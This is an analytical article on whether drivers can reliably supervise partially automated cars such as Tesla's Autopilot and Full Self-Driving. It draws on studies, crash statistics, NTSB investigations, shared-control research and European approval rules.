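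This is somewhat reassuring for carmakers, because the reminders changed drivers' behaviour and long lapses became rarer within weeks. But drivers who have learned to avoid the reminders may not be watching the road.

Glances down and over the shoulder rose by 9 points while glances at the car's central screen fell by 8, so the share of time drivers spent looking at the road can hardly have changed. Mueller and colleagues could not tell from the videos whether someone looking at the screen was checking the speed or choosing music. Drivers may therefore have replaced one distraction with another, or replaced useful checks with looking at a phone.

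A reminder also doesn't always mean that the driver was inattentive. At the time, the car measured engagement by force on the steering wheel, not with its cabin camera. In about half of the first-stage cases that annotators could code, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder appeared.

Mueller's sample has the opposite bias to Fridman's. Fridman's group looked at moments when drivers stepped in, while Mueller's looked at moments when the car detected a possible lapse in attention and issued a reminder. Neither sample includes ordinary stretches of motorway with no reminder and nothing to correct. Mueller's group also had no manual driving for comparison, and a month may be too short to show how owners eventually behave.

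The researchers had expected few or no lockouts, but there were 16, and one driver accounted for 12 of them. Three other drivers had the remaining four, and the other ten had none. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases within two seconds. According to Niedermeyer, MIT had screened the driving records of earlier short-term volunteers. If it did the same here, the driver with 12 lockouts may not be an extreme case among the general public.

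One such driver in a sample of fourteen is far too little evidence to estimate how common these drivers are. But if the true share were one in fourteen, a study of 34 owners would have about an 8 per cent chance of including none of them. That chance could easily be higher in a study that recruits enthusiasts.

### Drivers asleep on video

Falling asleep is the most extreme form of inattention. In September 2026 a US congressman wrote a letter about 43 drivers filmed asleep at the wheel. If the videos are genuine, drivers fall asleep on public roads as well as on Volvo's test track.

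The videos cannot show how often drivers fall asleep. Calculating a rate requires the total number of sleeping drivers and the total hours people drove with the same system, and the videos provide neither. Somebody has to notice a sleeping driver, film the car and publish the video. Most sleeping drivers probably go unseen, while one filmed by several people may appear more than once, and a video can be staged. The forty-three could be nearly all the cases or a tiny fraction of them.

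Videos also don't allow a fair comparison with manual driving. A driver who falls asleep while steering usually leaves the lane within seconds, before anyone can film them, whereas a car that holds its lane may carry a sleeping driver for miles. Videos would therefore show mostly automated cars even if drivers fell asleep equally often in both. They also can't identify the drivers whom automation saved from a crash after they dozed off, or those who dozed off only because the car was driving.

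### When the car needs less help

In all the Autopilot studies above, drivers used the cars mostly on larger roads, and the cars needed fairly frequent help. Mueller's cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, and the Warwickshire car ran a much older version. Tesla's current Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also drives through towns. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes a San Francisco Uber driver, Rohullah Hashimi, whose car took him through residential streets and past a construction zone, then parked at the top of a hill. He estimated that he relied on the system about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 34.8 per cent of miles in the MIT study.

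Hashimi also said that his score in Uber's app, which tracks braking and acceleration, had risen from 70 to 98 per cent. That suggests a smoother ride, but the score doesn't measure whether he would notice a mistake, and a driver who never touched the controls could score just as well.

If the underload account is right, city streets might make monitoring easier, because having more to look at than on a motorway should help drivers stay alert. But pedestrians and cyclists can appear at short range, so a driver whose attention lapses has less time to recover. Tesla now also uses the cabin camera to judge whether the driver is watching the road, so the habits that Mueller's drivers formed around steering-wheel reminders may not carry over.

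The MIT result is even harder to generalise, since the Tesla owners in Fridman's study may have stayed vigilant partly because they kept having problems with Autopilot. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same owners as the software improves, sample ordinary driving as well as interventions, and include people who wouldn't respond to a flyer at a Tesla service centre.

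## Is a supervised car safer than an ordinary driver?

Even if such a study found that owners missed a larger share of the car's mistakes as the software improved, their cars could still have become safer. The risk to everyone else on the road depends on how often the car and driver crash as a pair, and that rate would fall if the car's mistakes declined faster than the driver's attention did.

Let *f* be the number of errors the automation makes per hour that would end in a crash if nobody corrected them, and let *m* be the share that the driver fails to correct in time. These errors then cause *f* × *m* crashes per hour. The figures below are invented.

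| Automation errors (*f*) | Share the driver misses (*m*) | Crashes (*f* × *m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 hours | 1% | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 50% | 1 in 2,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 hours | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 100% | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 100% | 1 in 100,000 hours |

Suppose engineers cut software errors from one every 10 hours to one every 1,000, while the driver goes from missing 1 per cent of them to missing half. Errors are a hundred times rarer, but the driver is fifty times more likely to miss each one, so crashes only halve. If the driver had missed only 0.1 per cent at first and still ended up missing half, crashes would have become five times as frequent.

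Better automation is therefore more dangerous only when *m* grows by a larger factor than *f* shrinks. The growth in *m* is limited, because a driver can miss at most all of the errors. If a driver already misses half, that share can at most double, so any improvement that more than halves *f* must reduce crashes. Once the driver catches nothing, crashes fall in proportion to *f*. Improvements are risky before that point, when the car is good enough that drivers stop watching but still needs their supervision.

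The formula leaves out crashes that drivers cause by intervening wrongly, and the many crashes caused by other road users that neither the car nor its driver could avoid. It also treats *m* as a single number, although drivers may watch closely for one kind of error and ignore another.

### A thousand stop signs

Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, bases his argument in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* on that last point. He imagines a car that stops at only half of all stop signs. Its driver won't trust it and will be ready to brake at every sign. He then imagines a car that stops correctly at 999 signs in a row and tries to drive through the thousandth. He finds it hard to believe that any driver would be ready to brake quickly at that moment.

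He is probably right about the driver, but the better car may still be safer. Over 1,000 stop signs, it runs one even if its driver never intervenes. The worse car would run 500 if its driver never intervened, so if its driver misses 1 per cent of those, it runs five. For the worse car to be safer, its driver would have to miss fewer than one in 500.

Koopman makes a bolder claim about traffic lights. He calls a car that stops automatically at most lights, but not quite all, "arguably more dangerous" than one that never does, where the driver handles every light. Suppose that driver runs one red light in 10,000. If the automated car misses one in 1,000 and its driver catches half of those, together they run one in 2,000, which is five times as many. If the car misses only one in 100,000, it does better than the unaided driver even when the person in it is asleep. Both cars stop at "most,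 but not quite all" lights, so the claim is true at some levels of reliability and false at others.

Koopman expects drivers to learn which of a car's features are reliable. If the car handles traffic lights well but motorway exits badly, its driver will watch the exits. This suggests a danger that the simple formula leaves out. If a software update made a previously reliable feature slightly worse, errors would increase where drivers had stopped looking.

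Attention makes little difference to some errors. If the car swerves suddenly or accelerates hard, even a professional driver may react too slowly. Koopman wants manufacturers to treat such behaviour as a design defect rather than blame the driver. In the formula, *m* is already close to 1 for these errors, so complacency can't undo the benefit of fixing them.

### Insurance claims and crash records

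Nobody has measured *f* and *m* separately for cars on sale. The MIT study of Autopilot comes closest to estimating *m*, but only for a system that often needed help. Researchers can more easily compare the crash rates of cars with and without partial automation.

IIHS (2024) summarised two such comparisons for Nissan and BMW cars. Its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), found that owners of 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking made 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, reduced claims further. On BMWs, the warning and braking systems were associated with a 13 per cent reduction. Adding adaptive cruise control raised this to 25 per cent, and automatic steering made no further significant difference.

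Even the BMW result for cruise control is doubtful. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, reports that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and on some models worked at higher speeds. The better braking, rather than the cruise control, may explain the additional reduction in crashes.

HLDI's insurance claims don't show what kind of road a crash happened on, so a benefit on motorways could go unnoticed among thousands of car-park scrapes. Jessica Cicchino, who leads research at IIHS, therefore looked at police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. She counted only the types of crash that partial automation might prevent, and separated those on motorways from those on slower roads.

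ProPILOT Assist may not be the reason that Rogues equipped with it crashed less often. They ran into the vehicle in front 62 per cent less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance systems, compared with 49 per cent less often for those with only the warning and braking. Crashes in which the car left its lane were 44 per cent less common. But Cicchino found the same apparent benefit on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. Below 37 mph, it steers only when there is another vehicle to follow.

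Something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Cicchino suspected the headlights, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and because the difference in crash rates was largest in the dark. For BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes on either kind of road.

IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a fair reading of the data, but they don't show that drivers are bad monitors. If drivers had been missing many of the system's serious errors, one might expect cars with the system to crash more often, and they did not. However, the researchers knew only which cars had the system, not when it was on. If owners use it for a tenth of their miles, it could double the risk during those miles and raise the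 car's total by only about 10 per cent.

The cars in these studies were five to eleven years old in 2024, and newer systems may do better. In July 2026 Harkey said that partial automation "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he still worried about distraction, according to WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026). A newer HLDI study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 found that the benefits grew as the company bundled more features, according to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026). But the most advanced bundle combined emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, automatic high beams and lane warnings, so its results don't isolate the effect of letting the car drive.

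The evidence is much stronger for systems that leave the driving to the person, which Stanton called background automation. An emergency brake, for example, can prevent a crash without the driver supervising it. HLDI compared similar cars from model years 2017 to 2022 with and without a crash-avoidance package. Claims for damage to other vehicles were nearly 40 per cent less frequent with the package, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Crash-avoidance technology can raise repair bills — and still save drivers money*.

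### Tesla's own figures

Tesla claims a far larger benefit for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Unlike HLDI, Tesla knows when the system was on. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the company's October 2026 figures for North America, which cover twelve months and 9.48 billion miles with the system engaged.

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
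|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Manual Tesla, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Manual Tesla, without them | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| US average, as estimated by Tesla | 660,164 | 225,322 (estimate) |

A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint. A minor collision must involve a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts a crash against the system if it was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had since taken over. This rule is sensible because the count would otherwise miss crashes in which the software switched off just before impact.

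Tesla's headline claim is that supervised cars have nine times fewer major collisions than the US average. But a manually driven Tesla with active safety features goes three times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle, so only the remaining factor of three could come from supervised driving. Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the fine print undermines all of Tesla's headline claims. There, the company acknowledges that the US average describes cars more than 12 years old.

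The average is also based on a different definition of a crash. Tesla says it used a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. A car can need a tow without an airbag going off, which would make the average look worse than it should, but police never hear about many crashes, which would make it look better. The federal data had no matching split between motorways and other roads, or between major and minor collisions, so Tesla used the proportions from its own manually driven cars. Its claim of seven times fewer minor collisions is therefore not independent evidence about ordinary American drivers.

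The comparison with manually driven Teslas is much better, because the cars and sensors are similar, but road type still matters. Cicchino notes that interstates carried 26 per cent of American miles in 2021 but had only 10 per cent of crashes, so other roads had about three times as many crashes per mile. A system that people used only on interstates would look much safer than average driving even if it did not improve safety.

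Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier prepared for European approval, addresses part of this problem by comparing collisions within each class of road. Major collisions were 40 to 69 per cent less frequent with the system than in manual driving with active safety features, with the smallest reduction on local streets. Tesla says it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that readers should treat the results as "observational associations". It also did not separate the results by driver.

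Drivers' choices about when to use the system could explain much of the difference in crash rates. Suppose a tenth of all miles are ten times as dangerous as the rest, and drivers always handle those miles themselves. If they use the system for a quarter of their driving, roughly the share implied by Tesla's mileage figures, manual driving will have 2.2 times as many crashes per mile even if the system has no effect. These assumptions are harsh on the system, since some drivers do use it in fog and at roadworks, yet they don't produce the full threefold difference. Tesla's figures are therefore some evidence of a real benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

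Results from elsewhere suggest that the benefit varies by region. In Australia and New Zealand, cars using the system had 40 per cent fewer collisions of any kind than manually driven Teslas, according to techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km*. The North American figures imply a reduction of about 60 per cent. The reported distances for Australia and New Zealand imply only about 90 collisions with the system on, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. techAU also treats an insurer's discount for people who use the system as confirmation that it is safer. An insurer can offer such a discount simply because these customers claim less, which could equally be because careful drivers subscribe.

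Raw crash counts, by contrast, can make supervised driving look more dangerous than it is. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. But more than half of all Full Self-Driving miles were driven in Tesla's latest twelve months, so the crash rate could have fallen even as the count rose.

Even a fair comparison would not show how much the driver contributes to safety. At an average of 30 mph, one major collision in 6 million miles is one in about 200,000 hours. If the software alone would crash once in 1,000 hours, drivers must be preventing at least 199 of every 200 crashes. If it would crash once in 100,000 hours, drivers could prevent only half and the collision rate would be the same. A carmaker that wants to remove the driver needs to know which case is closer to the truth.

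Waymo's driverless taxis avoid this problem because they don't rely on a driver to catch errors. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that the taxis had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which incidents a reasonable person would have reported, and they limit the result to the vehicles they studied. The study shows that a car can do well without a human monitor, but it does not show that a supervised Tesla can do well.

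### What "failed to monitor" means

Crash investigations provide far more detail about single events than any of these statistics. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes from March 2018 in which the person at the wheel was not watching the road.

In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a street at night. A paid operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the automation. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had been operating the vehicle for about 19 minutes. She was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. At 39 mph, the car was then about 17 metres from Herzberg, too close to stop even if the operator had braked instantly. She began to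 steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automation while distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that failings at Uber contributed, including inadequate assessment of safety risks. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

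These findings are compatible. The operator's job was to watch, and if she had done it, Herzberg might well have survived. But Uber can't tell from this how many other operators would have kept watching on the same quiet streets night after night. Investigators see an error that an operator missed but have no record of the errors that other operators caught, so even a hundred such investigations would not give a value for *m* in the formula.

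The other crash killed a man driving his Tesla Model X with Autopilot on in Mountain View, California. The car hit a crash attenuator, a barrier meant to soften impacts, which an earlier collision had damaged. The NTSB found that the driver had been using a game on his phone and cited distraction as part of the probable cause.

In *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors disputes the word "distraction". It argues that people can be distracted only from something they are doing, and that this driver had largely stopped driving. His hands had been off the wheel for about a third of the time since he switched on Autopilot. The institute prefers "inattention" and wants investigators to ask why he had become inattentive.

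The two words suggest different remedies. If the phone drew the driver away from his task, the obvious answer is to keep phones out of drivers' hands. But if Autopilot had already left him with little to do, he might have found something else to occupy him even without a phone. The institute also rejects the NTSB's conclusion that familiarity with the car played no part. The driver knew how to operate Autopilot, but after months of success he could have come to trust it too much. That is plausible, though the institute offers no direct evidence of what he believed. It accepts that he neglected his responsibility and that proper supervision might have prevented the crash.

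In March 2026 the NTSB concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free BlueCruise had contributed to two fatal crashes, and it called for stricter performance standards and better driver monitoring, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

### A recall and an engineering analysis

The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot on had hit stopped emergency vehicles, starting with 11 crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse, Digital Trends reports. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily.

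The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the automatic steering on and off, and added checks on the driver's attention. It could also suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. These changes were meant to reduce the share of the automation's errors that drivers miss, and did not necessarily improve its driving.

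Such an update can reach nearly every car without making drivers more attentive. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing its own tests of updated cars and crashes involving such cars. Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline lists no outcome for the inquiry.

NHTSA is concerned about the car as well as the driver when Tesla's Full Self-Driving is used in poor visibility. It is investigating whether the system detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras' view, and whether it warns the driver in time. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million Teslas and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

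According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect the poor visibility or alert the driver until just before impact. In several cases it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla said a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes, but NHTSA doubted that updates had fixed the problem. The agency could still close the case without finding a defect. Tesla has acknowledged that gaps in its data may have led it to underreport crashes.

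Monitoring an automated car is especially hard in fog, because the driver must watch the road and also guess how much the cameras can see. Koopman asks how anyone can know when haze has become thick enough to count as fog. He argues that the car itself should enforce limits on its use in such conditions.

### The police car at Fairfield

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a line of cones and flares on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car at motorway speed. The two officers inside were seriously injured. They had been dealing with an earlier fatal crash, and four lanes were closed. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that Full Self-Driving was on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

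The driver's statement is the main evidence that the system was in use. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on?* notes that the highway patrol did not say whether the system had been engaged throughout, and Digital Trends reports that investigators had not independently confirmed its use. No later finding has turned up. A driver who has injured two police officers has some reason to blame the car, although admitting he was asleep does little to clear him.

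If his account is accurate, the car failed to respond to the closure and nobody was awake to correct it. The highway patrol said that technology does not relieve drivers of their responsibility. This is legally correct, but legal responsibility does not ensure that a driver stays awake. The car's data logs may show whether the system was on and whether it issued alerts to wake him. According to Tesla's manual, camera-based monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes.

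## Can design keep the driver in the loop?

Engineers can fix a cabin camera that doesn't work in the dark, but how much that would help depends on why drivers fail as monitors. Some designs keep the driver steering, others help the driver to watch, and others do without a monitor. European regulators are deciding which of these designs to allow.

### Driver and car steering together

In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the same steering wheel at the same time. "Haptic" means that they interact through touch. It works roughly like this:

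1. The automation chooses a path and works out the steering angle that would follow it.
2. A motor applies a torque, or turning force, that pushes the wheel towards that angle.
3. The driver feels the push and can tell where the automation is trying to go.
4. The driver goes along with the push, adds to it or resists it, and the car follows the wheel.
5. If the driver resists, the automation keeps pushing instead of switching off.

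In a simple version, the motor behaves like a spring. Its torque is *k* × (desired angle − actual angle), where *k* is the stiffness. If *k* is 0.1 newton metres per degree, and we ignore the forces from the tyres, a driver needs 2 newton metres to hold the wheel 20 degrees away from the automation's desired angle, which is easy. If *k* is ten times as large, the driver needs 20 newton metres and will struggle.

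Either the driver or the automation can therefore prevail, depending on how stiff the spring is and how hard the driver pushes. A softer spring makes it easier for the driver to correct the automation but harder for the automation to correct the driver. Engineers have to choose the stiffness without knowing which of the two will be wrong.

Most Level 2 cars use traded control, in which the automation steers until the driver takes over. The same software can instead share control with the driver, as de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. Lane-keeping assistance that nudges the wheel is a basic form of shared control already on sale. Abbink's laboratory also built an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot, using the same inputs as adaptive cruise control.

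Stanton's background automation interferes less because it acts only when a crash is close. Emergency braking may not start until about 0.8 seconds before impact, and Abbink remarks that no driver keeps a foot on the accelerator and relies on the system to brake. Complacency is therefore a smaller problem, and insurance claims already show a benefit. But drivers buy Level 2 so that they can rest, and background systems don't let them do that.

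### A classroom debate about automation

For about ten years, de Winter and Abbink argued over shared and traded control in front of students, and Petermeijer then looked for common ground. Their written version begins with six pitfalls of automation:

- Loss of awareness: people lose track of the road, or of what the automation is doing.
- Deskilling: they get worse at a task they no longer practise.
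- Unbalanced workload: they have too little to do, and then suddenly too much.
- Behavioural adaptation: they use up the safety benefit, for example by driving faster.
- Misuse: they rely on the automation more than it deserves.
- Disuse: they switch off automation that would have helped.

The evidence for these is uneven. De Winter admits that deskilling through automation has little experimental support. In a 1958 experiment, people who had not practised a tracking task for one or two years recovered their skill in about fifteen minutes, but a driver who takes over at a row of cones has only seconds.

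Abbink blames the pitfalls on traded control, not on automation itself. A driver who constantly feels the automation's forces should notice its limits sooner, stay busier and keep in practice. He points to a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers using shared control stayed in their lane, while everyone who had left the steering to the automation ran off the road.

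He also cites a study in which drivers kept to their lane better with shared control than when steering by hand, and better than the system did with nobody holding the wheel. He takes this as a sign that driver and automation together are better than either alone. But the system tested without a driver was the gentle guidance designed for sharing, so the result is weak evidence about software built to steer by itself.

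De Winter replies that shared control brings small benefits and many of the same pitfalls. On a narrow simulated road, drivers averaged 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with shared control and 8.7 without it. With shared control they also drove faster, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, which adds about 15 per cent to the energy of a crash. The researchers could prevent this by fading the guidance out at high speed. When the driver and the automation agree, the forces may be too weak to feel, so the driver may not know whether the system is on. When they disagree about a lane change, they push against each other, and an annoyed driver may switch the system off.

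His strongest numbers come from a simulator experiment on emergency steering to avoid a pedestrian. He supposes that the automation steers correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1 per cent. He expects 10 collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steers alone, 55 with stiff shared control and 228 with soft. He calculates that the automation would do better alone even if it were wrong in a quarter of emergencies.

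This supports letting the car act alone in an emergency, but it provides little evidence about a driver who supervises. In the experiment, traded control disconnected the steering wheel, so drivers could not have corrected the automation. The calculation also covers only real emergencies. Cars spend nearly all their time outside them, and if the system sometimes swerved when nothing was wrong, drivers would need to be able to stop it. Abbink wanted to leave emergency systems out of the debate because they do something no driver could do. De Winter called that a debating trick, but a system that acts in the last second does require much less of a driver than one that steers for an hour.

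Petermeijer proposes that the choice between traded and shared control depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a simple road, the car can warn the driver early, and traded control works well. On a more complex road, the car's limits are harder to predict, and a driver who is already steering can correct it at once. In a city, nobody can predict how much time the driver will get to react, so he wants the driver either to share control or to keep their hands near the wheel. In the most complex traffic, he expects manual driving to replace even shared control.

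This rule seems sensible, but it is still a hypothesis. De Winter and colleagues drew the curves behind it without data, and expect the boundary to move as software improves. Petermeijer also concedes that there is little evidence for Abbink's central claim. After months with shared control, drivers might keep their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Abbink accepts that traded control is best once carmakers take responsibility while the automation is on. He objects to a car that steers by itself while its driver is legally responsible.

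### Twenty-four drivers and a missed motorcyclist

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs when the automation failed without warning, and asked whether drivers felt in control and responsible. Under "meaningful human control", an automated system responds to the reasons of the people concerned, and responsibility for what it does can be traced to at least one person.

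The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove repeatedly along a winding two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles amid oncoming traffic. They could steer but not brake. After one drive by hand, they did four with shared control and four with traded control, each lasting under two minutes. In every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected the rider.

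With traded control, the automated steering switched off when the driver applied a small torque (0.2 newton metres) and began to return one second after the driver stopped. With shared control, the driver and the automation both kept applying torque to the steering wheel.

Drivers responded to the failure sooner with shared control, a large difference of 1.33 standard deviations. Their peak force was lower, and they kept a slightly longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. The researchers found no reliable difference in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and the automation pushed against each other.

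The faster response with shared control may come partly from how it was measured. With shared control, a response began when the driver's torque opposed the automation's, which can happen if the driver just holds the wheel still. With traded control, it began when the driver gained authority over the steering. Time to collision is a fairer comparison, and shared control's advantage on that measure was much smaller, at 0.35 standard deviations.

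Drivers' feelings were harder to predict. Of fifteen expected links between what drivers did and how they rated the experience, the data supported only one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them, although the car was following a recorded path and had no understanding of any driver. Drivers who reacted later tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected, possibly because a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which feels more like control.

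Neither design reliably made people feel responsible. One participant felt less responsible with traded control after letting go of the wheel, and another with shared control when the system seemed to force a manoeuvre. A law that blames the driver may therefore feel unfair in either kind of car, though this is based on only a few comments.

George and colleagues used deliberately simple versions of both designs and treat their results as a preliminary test of a method. The experiment also can't show whether shared control prevents complacency, because participants had heard that the car might fail, and it failed in every automated drive. To test Abbink's claim properly, researchers would have to let drivers get used to each system and then stage a single failure.

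### Helping people watch

Most carmakers have kept traded control and added ways to hold the driver's attention. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) surveys influential studies of people who supervise automation and sorts their recommendations into six areas. Many of the studies made recommendations in more than one area.

| Solution area | Share of studies |
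|---|---|
| Avoid giving people the supervising job | Under about 5% |
| Reduce the job, with less time or fewer automated functions | About 50% |
| Change how the job feels, for example by sharing responsibility | Under about 20% |
| Train, reward or select supervisors | About 50% |
| Support people's thinking and their understanding of the system | About 70% or more |
| Use information about the road and surroundings | About 70% or more |

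The shares show what researchers recommend, but not whether those recommendations work. The low figure for avoiding the supervisory role is unsurprising, because the survey's purpose was to find ways to keep supervisors engaged.

Cars on sale around 2017 did little to check whether the driver was paying attention. Of the seven makes that Cabrall and colleagues examined, only Cadillac used a camera pointed at the driver. Most of the others judged attention from the steering. Infiniti's system appeared not to react to an inattentive driver at all.

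Tesla's alerts had the most stages. The car first showed a message to hold the wheel, and the edge of the display began to flash two seconds later. Beeps followed at 15 and 25 seconds. At 30 seconds the car locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip and began to slow down, and at 37 seconds it switched on its hazard lights. At 110 km/h, a car covers more than 900 metres in the 30 seconds between the first message and the lockout. The alerts can discourage drivers from letting go of the wheel, but they are far too slow to save a driver already heading for a stopped lorry.

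Faster reminders bring drivers' eyes back to the road but don't always make them ready to act. In Volvo's test, drivers looked at the obstacle and still hit it. The reminders may still have prevented crashes, but nobody knows how many, because Volvo never tested drivers without them in a car that failed to brake. A display of what the car has detected might help drivers who are waiting for it to brake, but it would also give them something else to look at.

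In March 2024, IIHS rated how well 14 partial automation systems guarded against misuse and inattention. It looked for systems that monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate alerts quickly, and slow the car and lock the driver out of the system if the driver doesn't respond. None earned the top rating of "good". Lexus's Teammate was "acceptable", GM's Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were "marginal", and the other eleven, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving and Ford's BlueCruise, were "poor". IIHS rated design features, not crash rates, and software updates may have changed some of the systems since.

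IIHS also wanted steering assistance to stay on when the driver adds some steering, because drivers learn not to steer if doing so switches the system off. This adds a little shared control to a test of monitoring. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, looks for something similar. In *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, it praises Porsche for blending the car's steering smoothly with the driver's, and for ending assistance when a driver ignores the car's warnings.

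### Cars that need no monitor

A Level 3 car with an automatic safe stop does not rely on the driver to notice a failure. Mercedes' first version worked on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h and was designed to give the driver ten seconds' notice before they had to take over, according to de Winter and colleagues. An automatic stop is fairly safe in a slow queue but much less safe in fast traffic, which helps explain why carmakers have kept the permitted speeds low.

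The driver still has to stay awake, notice the prompt and be fit to drive within seconds. Abbink expects deskilling and behavioural adaptation to remain problems even with longer notice. The automatic stop deals with a driver who does nothing, but not with one who grabs the wheel and steers badly.

Passengers in a driverless taxi do not have to monitor it, but companies usually test the software beforehand with somebody in the driver's seat who does. The Uber operator in Tempe had that job. Abbink notes that when test drivers could not come to work during the COVID-19 pandemic, the main developers of "driverless" cars had to stop driving them. Removing the driver from the finished car moves the monitoring to paid employees, whom a company can train, rotate and limit to short shifts.

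### What European rules allow

UN Regulation 171 sets rules for driver control assistance systems, which broadly means Level 2. It gives the driver the job of monitoring and requires the car to help. According to Živě.cz's *Autonomní Tesly budou příští rok jezdit i v Evropě* (2024), under the version adopted in March 2024 the car warns a driver whose hands have been off the wheel for about five seconds, then adds sounds or vibration. The car can withhold assistance on later trips from a driver who relies on it too much. Manufacturers must report to the authorities every year, and the driver remains fully responsible.

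The regulation now allows hands-free driving on motorways. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also drives through towns and along country roads. On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave it provisional approval under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, an exemption for new technology that existing rules do not fully cover.

The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system after 18 months of testing, 1.6 million kilometres of European driving data and checks against more than 400 requirements. RDW's main argument, in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, is that "continuous and strict monitoring" of the driver makes the system "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems". According to *Dutch authorities have officially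 approved Tesla's FSD self-driving tech*, RDW's April statement had gone further and called the system "safer" than the others.

RDW compares the system with other assistance systems, not with an attentive person driving by hand. Such systems have shown little or no benefit beyond that of emergency braking and similar features, so matching them is a low standard. RDW also assumes, as carmakers do, that a car can detect and correct lapses of attention.

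RDW's figures from Dutch roads are more encouraging. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. The rate Tesla reports for manual driving with active safety features in North America would mean about seven major collisions over that distance. The comparison is rough because the roads differ, and it is valid only if "relevant incidents" includes every major collision.

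### The safety council's objections

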